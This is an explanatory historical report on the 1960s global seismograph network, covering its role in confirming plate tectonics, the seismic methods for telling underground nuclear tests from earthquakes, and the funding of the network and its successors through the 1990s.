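If new sea floor forms at the ridges, either the Earth is growing or old floor is disappearing somewhere. The obvious place to look was beneath island arcs, the curved chains of volcanic islands that run alongside many trenches. Earthquakes there lie in a zone that slopes down from the trench, reaching as deep as 700 kilometres.

The first strong evidence that this zone was a sinking plate came from outside the network. In the early 1960s Jack Oliver and Bryan Isacks set up their own seismographs in Fiji and Tonga, where deep earthquakes are especially common. In a recollection of *Deep earthquake zones, anomalous structures in the upper mantle, and the lithosphere*, Oliver writes that the National Science Foundation paid for the work and that Isacks spent 15 months in the South Pacific. They found that waves travelling up along the earthquake zone were faster and lost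 less strength than waves crossing a quiet part of the mantle. Oliver and Isacks concluded that a slab of cold, strong rock about 100 kilometres thick, much like the plate at the surface, extended down into the mantle.

The network then let seismologists check the movement at trenches around the world. An influential 1957 study had found mostly strike-slip faulting in island arcs, which did not fit the idea of one plate sliding under another. The newer records showed that this result came from unreliable readings. Isacks and colleagues found that the main shallow earthquakes at island arcs were thrusts, with the ocean side moving down beneath the land side. They also found a smaller number of normal-faulting earthquakes under the trench and just seaward of it. A thick plate that bends downwards stretches along its upper surface even if it is squeezed deeper down, so these earthquakes were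 compatible with compression at the trenches, though they had looked like evidence against it.

The most demanding check used the whole globe. Xavier Le Pichon, also at Lamont, had divided the Earth's surface into six rigid plates and calculated their movements from magnetic and topographic measurements at the ridges. On a sphere, any movement of one rigid plate relative to another is a rotation about a fixed pole. The speed at a point on their boundary is

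v = ωr sin θ

where ω is the rate of rotation, r is the Earth's radius and θ is the angle between the point and the pole. A plate that turns half a degree in a million years moves 5.6 centimetres a year at 90 degrees from the pole, but only half as fast at 30 degrees. Once measurements at the ridges have fixed the rotations, there is no freedom left to adjust the directions at the trenches.

Isacks, Oliver and Sykes compared Le Pichon's model with the focal mechanisms of about a hundred earthquakes and found remarkably close agreement. Each direction of movement was uncertain by about 20 degrees, and south of New Zealand the pole inferred from the earthquakes was about 10 degrees further south than Le Pichon's. But he had predicted the movements at the trenches from data gathered mostly at ridges thousands of kilometres away, assuming that the Earth was not growing. The agreement therefore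 meant that trenches were destroying sea floor about as fast as ridges were making it, so there was no need to suppose that the Earth was expanding rapidly.

Researchers also used the network to look for breaks between plates. Certain seismic waves travel efficiently through an unbroken plate but weaken at breaks. Because all the stations responded the same way, researchers could compare these waves across the world for the first time. National Academies Press reports that the results supported the simple plate model with few exceptions.

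Deeper earthquakes gave evidence about what moves the plates. In 1971 Isacks and Peter Molnar examined 204 reliable focal mechanisms of earthquakes within the mantle, including nearly all those they could obtain from the network's records for 1962 to early 1968. At intermediate depths, slabs were mostly stretching along their length if there were no deep earthquakes below, or if there was a gap in earthquakes before the deep ones began. Below about 300 kilometres, every slab was under compression along its length. Isacks and Molnar inferred that slabs sink under their own weight, which stretches them, and meet resistance further down, which compresses them. This raised the possibility that a sinking slab pulls the rest of its plate along.

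Large earthquakes occasionally strike far from any plate boundary, such as in Canada's St Lawrence Valley, and the 1968 paper had no simple explanation for them. Isacks, Oliver and Sykes admitted that they favoured the new theory, but they had searched for seismic evidence against it and found no serious obstacle. Charles Richter, who had devised the first magnitude scale, called their overview a valuable service in *Comments on paper by B. Isacks, J. Oliver, and L. R. Sykes* (1969). He thought the most significant questions concerned Japan and the Alpide belt, the earthquake-prone mountain chain from the Mediterranean to Indonesia.

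### How much did the network matter?

The best early evidence for sea-floor spreading came from magnetic surveys, not from earthquakes. In the 1950s ships began to survey the sea floor with magnetometers, which engineers had adapted from wartime devices for finding submarines. The surveys showed long stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism running parallel to the mid-ocean ridges.

When molten rock cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field, which has reversed many times. In 1963 the British geophysicists Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new sea floor at a ridge takes on the direction of the field at the time and then moves away, so that each reversal starts a new stripe. The width of a stripe can be used to calculate how fast the floor moved. If a stripe is 20 kilometres wide and the field kept one direction for half a million years, the floor moved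 4 centimetres a year. By 1966, researchers could match stripes from several oceans with the known dates of reversals (Vine, 1966). *Magnetic Anomalies over the Mid-Atlantic Ridge near 27°N*, published in *Science* in 1967, showed a pattern symmetrical about the ridge on ten survey lines.

Military money helped pay for these surveys too, but it did not come from the search for nuclear tests, so the stripes would have been found even without ARPA. Vine and Matthews used a survey of an Indian Ocean ridge made by HMS *Owen*, a Royal Navy ship, during an international scientific expedition. In the United States, the Navy was the main patron of deep-sea research after the war, largely because of submarines. The National Science Foundation also contributed, and its research ship *Eltanin* recorded one of the clearest sets of stripes in the South Pacific.

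Magnetic evidence had already changed many minds before the main seismic papers appeared. Sykes published his test in April 1967, and his paper began by saying that the magnetic evidence had added strong support to sea-floor spreading. Oliver recalls an "air of ferment" about spreading when he and Isacks worked out what lay beneath Tonga, and he says plate tectonics caught on with much of the profession at the American Geophysical Union's 1967 meetings. The 1968 overview and the map of 29,000 epicentres came too late to have started this change in opinion.

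Accounts of the theory's success differ in how much they credit seismology. BCcampus' *Geological Renaissance of the Mid-20th Century*, a textbook chapter, names two key areas of research, the Earth's magnetic history and the exploration of the ocean floor. LibreTexts lists the precise mapping of earthquakes as one of four developments that led to the theory, but says the "clinching evidence" for seafloor spreading came from rock cores that the drilling ship *Glomar Challenger* collected from 1968. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* (2019), a conference abstract on the network's successor, says only that the network's earthquake locations "helped lay the foundation". The National Research Council panel wrote that the network's data played a "key role" in seismology's contribution. The panel had a reason to be generous because it was asking for money to keep the network running,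 but even its wording doesn't specify how large seismology's contribution was.

*The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (Le Pichon, 2019), a participant's recollection, helps reconcile these accounts. Le Pichon recalls that earth scientists were compelled to accept the theory between 1960 and 1968. They weighed the observations that fitted against those that did not, and set the unexplained ones aside for later. In such a judgement, a second line of evidence is especially persuasive if it could have contradicted the theory. The magnetic stripes recorded movement over millions of years, but critics could still look for another explanation. The earthquakes Sykes studied showed the sea floor moving in the present, in a direction that the older explanation ruled out.

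The network confirmed important parts of the theory and probably hastened its acceptance, but did not cause it. For spreading at the ridges, it may have saved only a year or two, since the magnetic stripes were already persuasive and the drill cores were on their way. It supplied about three-quarters of the stations in Sykes's test, and without them he might have had to wait years for enough large earthquakes in the right places. The network made a greater difference at the trenches. Oliver and Isacks had found a slab beneath Tonga with their own instruments, but only earthquakes could show which way the plates were moving at trenches around the world, and the older records had led to the wrong answer.

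## Did the same records help to identify nuclear tests?

The network's records did help to tell explosions from earthquakes. During the 1960s seismologists found that an underground explosion makes much weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong P-waves, and every station in the network had instruments to record both kinds of wave. The records helped through this difference rather than through the direction of the first P-wave motion, the method the Geneva experts had chosen.

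### Three rules that failed

First motion failed mainly because noise often hid the first swing, so many distant P-waves seemed to have no clear start. According to Richards and Zavales, American seismologists decided after Hardtack II that the first swing had to be at least three times as high as the noise, up from twice. Small explosions were the least likely to meet this standard. Western delegates at Geneva also warned that a host country could make an upward motion look like a downward one by switching a few wires, and Sykes later found stations in the network where this had happened by accident.

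Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who had studied quarry blasts, looked for S-waves instead. These body waves travel more slowly than P-waves and shake the rock from side to side. Earthquakes make strong S-waves because the two sides of a fault slide past each other, whereas an explosion mainly pushes outward. Leet noticed that distant records of explosions often showed a strong P-wave and no S-wave, a pattern he called the "lonesome P". But many explosion records contained S-waves.

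A third rule concerned Love waves, surface waves that shake the ground sideways. In theory, a simple explosion makes only the other main kind of surface wave, Rayleigh waves, which roll the ground up and down. Yet many tests in Nevada, especially those in hard rock, produced unmistakable Love waves. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, explain that the rock was already under stress. When an explosion shattered the rock around it, it released some of that stress, which made waves like those of a small earthquake. *Determination of source parameters by amplitude equalization of seismic surface waves* supports this explanation with three American explosions, whose wave patterns fitted an outward push combined with a release of strain.

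Sykes and Evernden believe that the Love waves did much to defeat President Kennedy's attempt at a comprehensive test ban in 1963, and that the world might have had one if seismologists had done the necessary research. But the Senate might have rejected such a treaty anyway.

### Comparing two kinds of wave

All three rules depended on whether a record contained some feature. The method that succeeded compares the sizes of two waves from the same event. Body-wave magnitude (mb) comes from P-waves with a period of about one second and a wavelength of about 8 kilometres. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) comes from Rayleigh waves with a period of about 20 seconds and a wavelength of about 70 kilometres. A shallow event with a low Ms for its mb is probably an explosion.

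Part of the reason is that earthquakes take longer. If a fault breaks along three kilometres and the break spreads at three kilometres a second, the earthquake takes one second. A comparable explosion might shatter rock out to 300 metres with a shock wave travelling at six kilometres a second, which takes a twentieth of a second. Sykes and Evernden put the difference in duration at 6 to 40 times. Because its push is shorter and more compact, an explosion produces mostly short waves, and relatively fewer long ones than an earthquake.

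The type of movement matters too. Slip on a fault makes strong S-waves, which add to the Rayleigh waves near the surface. It also sends out strong P-waves in some directions and weak ones in others, so averaging over many directions lowers an earthquake's mb by 0.4 to 1 unit from its peak. An explosion sends equal P-waves in all directions, so averaging does not lower its mb.

James Brune, Alvaro Espinosa and Jack Oliver published the first large comparison in 1963, using more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions in California and Nevada. When the short-period waves were the same size, most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times as large as the largest from any explosion. A few earthquakes might still be mistaken for explosions. The study also covered only one region and used short-period waves recorded fairly close to the source, and such recordings would not be available for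 a Soviet test.

The United States set off an underground nuclear explosion called Long Shot on Amchitka Island in the Aleutians on 29 October 1965. Berry's *Earthquakes or Explosions?*, a 1967 account from the California Institute of Technology, describes how researchers there and at Lamont compared it with 29 earthquakes from the same area, so that differences in local geology would not mislead them. Long Shot had a body-wave magnitude (mb) of 6.1 but a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of only 3.9. An earthquake with the same mb would normally have an Ms of about 5.7, and most of the 29 earthquakes were close to that relationship. The gap of 1.8 units means that Long Shot's surface waves were about 60 times smaller than those of a typical earthquake with the same mb.

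Richards and Zavales give the expected Ms as about 6.1, which would make the surface waves nearly 160 times too small. But Lamont's report to its military sponsors, *Research Directed Toward the Use of Long and Intermediate Period Seismic Waves* (McCamy, 1968), also gives 5.7. The 6.1 may be a slip, since it is the same as the explosion's mb.

Robert Liebermann and Paul Pomeroy of Lamont then tried the method on two events in southern Algeria, where France was testing. The surface waves were much smaller than those of most earthquakes with similar P-waves, and they identified both events as underground explosions. They later compared earthquakes and explosions in five regions, including central Asia and the Soviet Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. For events above about mb 5, they could separate the two groups in every region. However, both earthquakes and explosions in the western United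 States differed from the world average. McCamy reports that researchers therefore had to compare explosions with earthquakes from the same region.

### How many earthquakes remained in doubt?

Sykes and Evernden describe a trial on all 948 earthquakes of mb 4.5 or more recorded worldwide in 162 days of 1972. About 90 per cent were more than 30 kilometres deep, more than 25 kilometres out to sea, or both. Nobody could have put a bomb that deep, and underwater microphones would easily pick up an explosion in the ocean. Comparing Ms with mb identified the remaining 10 per cent as earthquakes. Lynn Sykes and others published a similar result in 1983, which Richards and Zavales summarise.

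The magnitude comparison was therefore needed for only about 95 of the 948 events. Location and depth measurements were enough to classify the rest, but these could be wrong. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome about 350 metres down in salt in New Mexico. Seismologists calculated its depth from the seismic waves as about 130 kilometres, so the depth rule would have classified it as an earthquake. They had assumed that waves travel through the crust at the same speed everywhere. Once they knew the local speeds they could correct for the differences, but they were less sure of their estimates for regions where nobody had measured those speeds.

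In 1972 the United States gave a United Nations disarmament committee a list of 25 "anomalous" events that seemed to show the magnitude method failing. Sykes and two colleagues re-examined them in 1976 and found that about half had the magnitudes of ordinary earthquakes. The original figures were unreliable because most had come from only one or two stations. Several other events were 25 to 50 kilometres deep, where certain earthquakes make weak Rayleigh waves but strong Love waves. The researchers used the older first-motion method to identify the remaining events, a sequence in Tibet, as earthquakes, because several stations had recorded a downward first motion.

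Sykes and Evernden were arguing for a test ban, but later results support their case. *Seismology and CTBT Verification* (Richards 2000) reports a preliminary study of data from an international monitoring network. The comparison of magnitudes cleared about 80 per cent of shallow events as earthquakes and did not wrongly clear any nuclear explosion. When the method failed, it usually left an earthquake under suspicion. For a country worried about cheating, this is the safer mistake, though each doubtful earthquake could still lead to a demand for an inspection.

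The method is less useful for small events, because they produce almost no 20-second waves, whatever their cause. A study of Nevada in 1971 found that it still worked a little below mb 4, where surface waves from earthquakes were on average about six times as large as those from explosions. The government did not release this result for several years. The National Research Council's chapter *CTBT Monitoring Technical Challenges that Drive Research* also finds that the method works well for events above mb 4, and recommends other measurements, made closer to the source, for smaller ones.

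### What did a magnitude mean in kilotons?

A test ban limits explosions, so governments also needed to convert magnitudes into yields. Richards and Zavales give three formulas, in which Y is the yield in kilotons. Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist, appears to have used the first for his 1959 forecast.

| Formula | Based on | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | Early Nevada tests (1960) | about 19 kilotons |
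| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada tests in wet tuff, a soft volcanic rock (1981) | about 10 kilotons |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Balapan, part of the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk (1992) | about 2.5 kilotons |

For Balapan, the formula gives a yield of about 2.5 kilotons at magnitude 4.75, because (4.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 is 0.4 and 10 to the power 0.4 is about 2.5. The first number in each formula is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. In 1959 the Americans put this magnitude at 3.65 and the Soviets at 4.2. The later figure for Nevada tuff lies between the two, and the Balapan figure of 4.45 is higher than both.

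The formulas differ because some rocks turn more of an explosion's energy into seismic waves, and because the mantle beneath some regions weakens P-waves more. Gnome gave the Americans their first clear evidence of this. They had expected an explosion in salt to produce a signal about two and a half times smaller than one in tuff, but Gnome's signals were larger than those from a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada. An earlier hint came in March 1960, when the Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia, in Central Asia, and reported that it shook the ground as much as five kilotons would have in the rock used for Rainier. Albert Latter said he did not accept the claim without details, but modern formulas support it.

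Using a Nevada formula for Soviet tests made them look too large. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons from 1976. A 150-kiloton explosion at Balapan would have an mb of about 6.1, which the 1981 Nevada formula would convert to roughly 470 kilotons. American officials cited reports of Soviet violations as a reason to renegotiate the treaty. Sykes and Evernden concluded that the reports rested on this error and that no Soviet test had exceeded the limit, though several came close. They could check the P-wave estimates against surface waves, because the relation between Ms and yield is nearly the same everywhere for explosions in hard rock. At Semipalatinsk, the Nevada formula had given yields from P-waves more than four times as high as those from surface waves.

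The same error had inflated Romney's forecast of 100 to 500 ambiguous earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China. A five-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 4.4 by the early formula but almost 5.0 by the Balapan formula, and earthquakes of the larger size are about a quarter as common. Romney also believed that about 20,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, nearly three times the modern figure. A rough calculation that corrects only these two numbers reduces the forecast to between 10 and 50 a year. Accurate locations and depths, along with the comparison of magnitudes, could then remove nearly all of those.

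The limit of mb 4.5 in the 1972 trial corresponds to about five kilotons in Nevada tuff and just over one kiloton at Balapan. The Geneva experts had also aimed for five kilotons, using control posts that were never built.

### The network, the arrays and the Air Force

The Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test on 11 October 1961, within weeks of the network's first installations. Six of the new stations and one in Sweden detected it, and a Swedish defence report the next year apparently identified it as nuclear. But when the US Atomic Energy Commission announced another Soviet test on 2 February 1962, the press widely reported that test as the first, and few lists of tests corrected the mistake before the 1980s. The October test had a magnitude of about 4.8, which corresponds to a yield of 22 kilotons under the early Nevada formula, or about three under the Balapan formula,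 if that applies to that part of the site. Several of the network's stations also detected a French test in Algeria on 1 May 1962.

The network was not designed as an alarm system. Stations had to send their photographic sheets to the United States for copying, and none were in the Soviet Union. Richards and Zavales think the network would have needed more stations to monitor Eurasia properly, even for a ban that covered only tests of magnitude 4.75 and above. Its long-period instruments also magnified ground motion at most 6,000 times, too little for small tests. By 1971 Lamont was running an experimental seismograph deep in a New Jersey mine at magnifications of up to 330,000. McCamy (1971), in *Research directed toward the use of long and intermediate period seismic waves*, reports that with this instrument 40-second surface waves were better than 20-second ones for telling earthquakes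 from explosions, because the difference between the two was up to four times as large.

ARPA relied on arrays to pick up faint signals. An array is a group of seismometers a short distance apart. A computer shifts their traces in time so that a wave from one direction lines up, then adds them together. The signal grows with every trace, while much of the noise cancels. If the noise at each seismometer is independent, 100 seismometers give ten times the signal-to-noise ratio of one. The United States planned seven small arrays to detect Soviet tests. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, seemed able to detect events of magnitude 4 from more than 3,200 kilometres away, but could not reliably identify tests below about five kilotons. A much larger array in Montana had 525 seismometers.

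These arrays did not replace the magnitude comparison. Filson and Bungum (1972), in *Initial Discrimination Results from the Norwegian Seismic Array*, used an array in Norway chiefly to measure the weak surface waves of events in central Asia and western Russia, so they could compare Ms with mb. But an array samples the waves in only one area. When Lamont's researchers measured the surface waves of single earthquakes at 25 of the network's stations in the United States, the wave heights varied by a factor of ten or more, largely because the Earth's structure focuses the waves in some places and spreads them in others. A tenfold difference in height changes Ms by a whole unit, which is more than the average gap between earthquakes and explosions in Nevada. Readings from stations around the world guarded against this error, as the 25 "anomalous" events later confirmed.

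The Air Force had its own monitoring system, including the listening stations around the Soviet Union. Its Technical Applications Center also managed research for ARPA. The title page of *Long Range Seismic Data from the Lake Superior Seismic Experiment 1963-1964* (Mansfield and Evernden, 1966) shows that the centre's Vela Seismological Center prepared the report for Vela Uniform and that Romney approved it. The network was therefore not the government's only means of watching Soviet tests, and probably not its main one. It mattered more to scientists outside the government, who could use its open records to develop identification methods and check official claims.

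### One set of measurements, two uses

Seismologists had to know what ordinary earthquakes look like to recognise an explosion, and the network's long-period records were useful for studying earthquakes and identifying tests. Researchers studying the mid-ocean ridges could use the first motion on a trace to work out how the fault had slipped. To check for a nuclear test, a seismologist could measure the height of the surface waves later in the same trace and use the calibration pulse to convert it into a magnitude.

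An earthquake off northern Siberia on 25 August 1964 shows how closely studying the crust and identifying nuclear tests were related. Its mb was 6.1, the same as that of the Long Shot nuclear test. Sykes used it as one of his best examples of the crust stretching at a ridge, and the downward first motions that revealed the stretching also proved that it was not an explosion. McCamy's 1968 report to ARPA and the Air Force presented Sykes's work on the ridges as evidence for telling earthquakes from explosions. It included the 1968 overview of plate tectonics by Isacks, Oliver and Sykes among the results of the same contract.

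The sponsors adopted the idea, and in Lamont's next contract, from 1968 to 1971, they explicitly asked for research on the parts of the new theory that bore on detecting and identifying seismic events. McCamy's 1971 report gives several examples of how the theory could help. Accurate maps of the earthquake belts show where natural events are likely, so an event elsewhere deserves a closer look. Old continental interiors and sinking plates carry some waves with little loss, so stations in the right places could detect weaker events. McCamy mostly described these as benefits still to come, and a laboratory writing to its military sponsor had good reason to emphasise them.

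Some of the work had little to do with nuclear tests. The 1968 report also covers waves that the 1964 Alaska earthquake set off in water channels on the Gulf Coast, and a new estimate of the size of the Earth's core. The magnitude method needed well-measured earthquakes, but it did not depend on plate tectonics to explain them. Brune and his colleagues published their comparison in 1963, before the theory existed.

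Other parts of Vela Uniform offered very little to earth science. Project Dribble was meant to test whether a large cavity could muffle an explosion. In 1962 its managers planned a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig. Researchers with the Montana array practised finding a hidden test by adding the signal from the Long Shot explosion to the record of an earthquake from Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Their best techniques made the explosion stand out three to four times as clearly, which was valuable for detecting secret tests but taught seismologists little about earthquakes.

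The overlap also changed as governments became interested in smaller explosions. Below about magnitude 4, seismologists have to rely on higher-frequency waves that travel through the crust and uppermost mantle, and these differ so much between regions that a method can work in one and fail in another. Mine blasts can also resemble small nuclear tests. Civilian seismology helps here by showing what normal signals look like in each region. Richards points out that seismologists learn this from the open records of the hundreds of institutions that now run seismometers, many of them to monitor earthquake hazards.

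## Who paid for the network and the research after 1967?

In 1967 the Defense Department stopped paying for the network's stations, which then depended on civilian agencies with small budgets and other priorities. ARPA, the department's research agency, continued to sponsor research on detecting nuclear tests until 1996.

### What the stations cost

By 1967 Vela Uniform had spent about $9 million on the network, according to National Academies Press. American institutions had contributed more than $2.7 million and foreign scientific organisations perhaps more than $6.5 million. The money paid for seismographs, photographic equipment, installation, maintenance and repair. The three amounts total about $18.2 million, or roughly $156,000 for each of the 117 stations running at the end of that year.

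The Defense Department paid only about half the cost. Foreign organisations paid about 36 per cent, though that estimate is uncertain, and American institutions paid 15 per cent. Because the hosts had put in their own money and staff, they probably had more reason to keep their stations going when American support ran short.

The network's stations produced the records that earth scientists used most, but they were a minor expense for Vela Uniform. The programme spent $202 million on seismology before 1970, including large sums on arrays such as the one in Montana. The network's $9 million is about 4.5 per cent of that total, but it covers spending only up to 1967. If Vela spent its money evenly, it had used about $160 million by mid-1967, and the network's share would be between 5 and 6 per cent.

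### How the network nearly failed

ARPA stopped funding the stations at the end of the fiscal year in June 1967, two months after Sykes published his test of Wilson's transform faults. ARPA's job was to develop new technology, so it probably saw little reason to maintain a finished network indefinitely. The Commerce Department was supposed to take over the cost, since its Coast and Geodetic Survey already ran the stations. But Congress deadlocked over the transfer, which left the network without a permanent budget.

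It had been cheap to run. The operating budget was less than $1 million a year, which included the technicians' annual visits. After 1967 several organisations each covered part of the cost:

- Local institutions took on some of the expenses of stations in the United States.
- The Commerce Department's Environmental Science Services Administration (ESSA), which had absorbed the Coast and Geodetic Survey, supported 31 stations run by American agencies.
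- The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $283,500 a year, of which $184,100 went to foreign stations and $99,400 to the data centre.

ESSA contributed about as much as NSF, so together they provided something like $570,000 a year. NSF's annual grant stayed the same, and its awards up to fiscal 1976 came to about $2.5 million, or roughly nine years at that rate. Consumer prices rose by about 70 per cent between 1967 and 1976, so by the end the grant was worth only $166,000 in 1967 dollars.

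The savings came largely from maintenance and training. When a National Academy of Sciences panel reported on the network in 1977, three-quarters of the stations had not had a calibration or maintenance visit in the previous five years. Operators could still tend the instruments and change the paper, and researchers could still use the calibration pulses to check each record, but technicians had also used those visits to correct stations that recorded upward motion as downward. The panel was surprised that the network had survived at all, and saw that the quality of the records was already declining.

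After the USGS took over the stations, it tried twice to get a budget for them. It asked for direct funding in fiscal 1976, but its parent, the Interior Department, deleted the item. The following year the department gave the network high priority, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget removed the funding. Meanwhile, NSF planned to cut its support for the data centre to $60,000 in fiscal 1977 and to nothing in fiscal 1978. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), ESSA's successor, agreed to pay the whole cost of copying and distributing records from then on, so the archive had a secure sponsor before the stations did.

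The panel considered closing the less useful stations but decided that the savings would be too small to justify the gaps in coverage. It asked for at least $860,000 a year (about $475,000 in 1967 prices) to run, maintain and improve the network. In 1977 ARPA spent $11 million on seismic research, nearly 13 times the panel's request.

The panel gave plate tectonics a prominent place in its case, but its members evidently did not expect past discoveries to be enough to win a budget. They also argued that the records could help with earthquake prediction, the search for geothermal energy and the choice of sites for nuclear reactors.

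The USGS kept the network going at a reduced level until 1996. In the late 1970s technicians added digital recorders to 13 of the stations, which became part of a new Global Digital Seismograph Network. Most of the others continued to record on paper.

### ARPA's research budgets from 1970 to 1987

ARPA's budget for seismic research also fell sharply in the 1970s, but from a much higher level. The National Research Council published the yearly figures without adjusting them for inflation. The third column below shows them in 2024 dollars, based on average US consumer prices.

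| Year | Budget ($ million) | In 2024 dollars ($ million) | Events in test-ban diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 31 | 251 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect |
| 1971 | 20 | 155 | |
| 1972 | 19 | 143 | |
| 1973 | 12 | 85 | |
| 1974 | 10 | 64 | United States and Soviet Union sign the Threshold Test Ban Treaty |
| 1975 | 9 | 52 | |
| 1976 | 12 | 66 | 150-kiloton limit begins; the two countries sign a treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions |
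| 1977 | 11 | 57 | United States, Soviet Union and Britain begin talks on a comprehensive ban |
| 1978 | 9 | 43 | |
| 1979 | 8 | 35 | |
| 1980 | 11 | 42 | Talks end without a treaty |
| 1981 | 15 | 52 | |
| 1982 | 18 | 59 | President Reagan decides not to resume the talks |
| 1983 | 18 | 57 | |
| 1984 | 14 | 42 | |
| 1985 | 14 | 41 | Soviet Union suspends its tests |
| 1986 | 15 | 43 | |
| 1987 | 16 | 44 | Soviet Union resumes testing; new US–Soviet talks begin |

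Between 1970 and 1979 the budget fell by 74 per cent in cash terms and 86 per cent after inflation. Part of the fall was probably natural, because ARPA had already paid for its large arrays. The figures cover fundamental research and array development but not operations at the Air Force Technical Applications Center, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier $202 million.

The budget did not follow the prospects for a treaty. It was still shrinking when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and it reached its lowest point in 1979, while negotiators were discussing a comprehensive ban. By 1982, after those talks had failed, it had more than doubled, though it was still worth less than a quarter of the 1970 budget. One possible reason for the increase is that officials were by then arguing over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton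 limit, which made measuring yields politically important even without a new treaty.

ARPA gave universities around $6 million a year until 1983, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research added about $0.5 million. If ARPA's contribution was that steady, it made up about a fifth of the agency's seismic budget in 1970 and three-quarters in 1979, so the deepest cuts must have fallen on arrays and other work outside universities. Even so, because of inflation, $6 million in 1983 bought only about 40 per cent of what it had bought in 1970.

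The same $6 million was about 21 times NSF's yearly grant to the network. So in the mid-1970s, a university seismologist could have had a Defense Department contract to study records from stations that nobody had the money to maintain.

From 1983 to 1990 an Air Force laboratory managed ARPA's fundamental research, while ARPA spent a growing part of its budget on arrays for recording events at shorter distances and on computers at its Center for Seismic Studies. University involvement declined as ARPA concentrated on building these systems. The centre later became the prototype for the data centre that now serves the international monitoring system for a comprehensive test ban.

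### IRIS and the Global Seismographic Network

Because the old network was ageing, a group of American universities founded the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology (IRIS) in 1984 with encouragement from the National Academy of Sciences, though *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* gives the date as 1983. IRIS planned a Global Seismographic Network of about 100 digital stations and later raised the goal to 150.

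The new instruments could record movements lasting hours as well as shaking that repeats ten times a second. Stations could also send their data in real time. The global network began operating in 1988, eight years before the old one closed, and its data were free to anyone.

It also had two regular sponsors. NSF paid for the stations that IRIS managed, and the USGS budget had a separate line for the global network, as the 1977 panel had wanted for the old network. IRIS's *2015 Review Global Seismographic Network Briefing Book* (2015) counts 153 stations. The University of California, San Diego, ran 41 of them for IRIS, the USGS ran about 100, and other organisations paid for the remaining 12. Local hosts still provided services free of charge, as they had in the 1960s.

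IRIS spent about $3.9 million on the global network in the year to June 2014, and the USGS allocated about $4.9 million for fiscal 2014. The total, about $8.7 million a year, was mostly for staff and operations. The regular budgets included no large sum for replacing equipment, although the instruments were worth $15 million to $20 million and would last perhaps 10 to 15 years. IRIS estimated that replacing them on schedule would cost $1 million to $2 million a year or more.

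This money came irregularly, often after events that had little to do with the age of the instruments. The great Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 led IRIS and the USGS to plan for new equipment. They got a large part of the money several years later, about $5 million each, when the government was looking for projects that could start quickly under the 2009 economic stimulus law. IRIS has put the total of such extra money over roughly the decade to 2015 at both $20.5 million and more than $22 million.

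Some of the extra money came from agencies concerned with nuclear tests. The Defense Department paid for additional sensors that responded better to quick shaking, to make the stations more useful for telling explosions from earthquakes. In the early 1990s it also contributed to IRIS's work in the former Soviet Union, where the old network had never had a station. That money covered portable instruments and data management as well as permanent stations, and IRIS did not strictly track how much went to the global network. In 2011 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, gave $5.7 million for new borehole sensors. The USGS could use the money to buy the sensors but not to install them.

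The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. That week, NSF's *Global Neighborhood Watch* (1996) announced that stations from the global network would be part of the treaty's monitoring system. Several still serve as auxiliary stations, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Global Seismology* (2025). The Defense and Energy departments improved the network, while NSF and the USGS paid its normal running costs.

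### The Air Force university programme

In 1990 Congress took money from ARPA to create a university seismology programme under the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The programme ran from 1991 to 1996 and issued 57 grants and contracts. From 1993 it awarded $3.3 million a year, plus $0.5 million to $0.9 million for the Air Force's Phillips Laboratory. Researchers used the money to study the Earth's structure beneath Eurasia, Africa, the Middle East and South America, and how waves from small events travel through the crust.

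Other scientists reviewed the proposals for quality, while ARPA and the Air Force's monitoring centre judged whether the work would be useful to them. Funding was a problem every year, and many leading seismologists chose not to take part. The programme also gave relatively low priority to detecting events and to working out how seismic waves behave in different regions, whereas *Conclusions and Recommendations*, from the National Academies' 1997 study of monitoring research, gives both high priority.

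In addition to these grants, Phillips Laboratory managed contracts for outside researchers with money from the Energy Department, the State Department, ARPA and several other agencies. Its budget was $11.3 million in fiscal 1995 and $9.7 million in fiscal 1996. Counting the Air Force grants, universities and some contractors shared about $12 million a year for basic and applied research.

The Defense Department eliminated both the university programme and the Phillips Laboratory programme in 1996, the year the United States signed the test-ban treaty. It put what remained, along with ARPA's test-monitoring research, under a new Nuclear Treaty Program Office. The office had $29.1 million in fiscal 1997, of which $20.3 million was for developing the international data centre and only $8.8 million was for outside research. Of the outside research money, $7.1 million was for seismology and the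 rest was for other ways of monitoring a ban, such as listening for sound waves in the ocean and the air or sampling the air for radioactive material.

### The move to the Energy Department

The Energy Department had meanwhile taken on more of the work. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* (Jih, 2024), a conference abstract by a State Department official, dates the change to a memorandum of 22 April 1994. The Defense Department handed over responsibility for applied seismic research, including its funding, and in return the Energy Department was to set up a monitoring programme at its national laboratories and keep supporting universities and companies through open competitions.

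The Defense Department continued some of its funding, giving outside researchers $8.8 million in fiscal 1997. The Energy Department gave them $3.7 million in fiscal 1995 and $4.4 million in fiscal 1996, but only about $0.4 million in fiscal 1997. The combined total for 1997, about $9.2 million, was nearly a quarter less than before and had to cover more kinds of monitoring.

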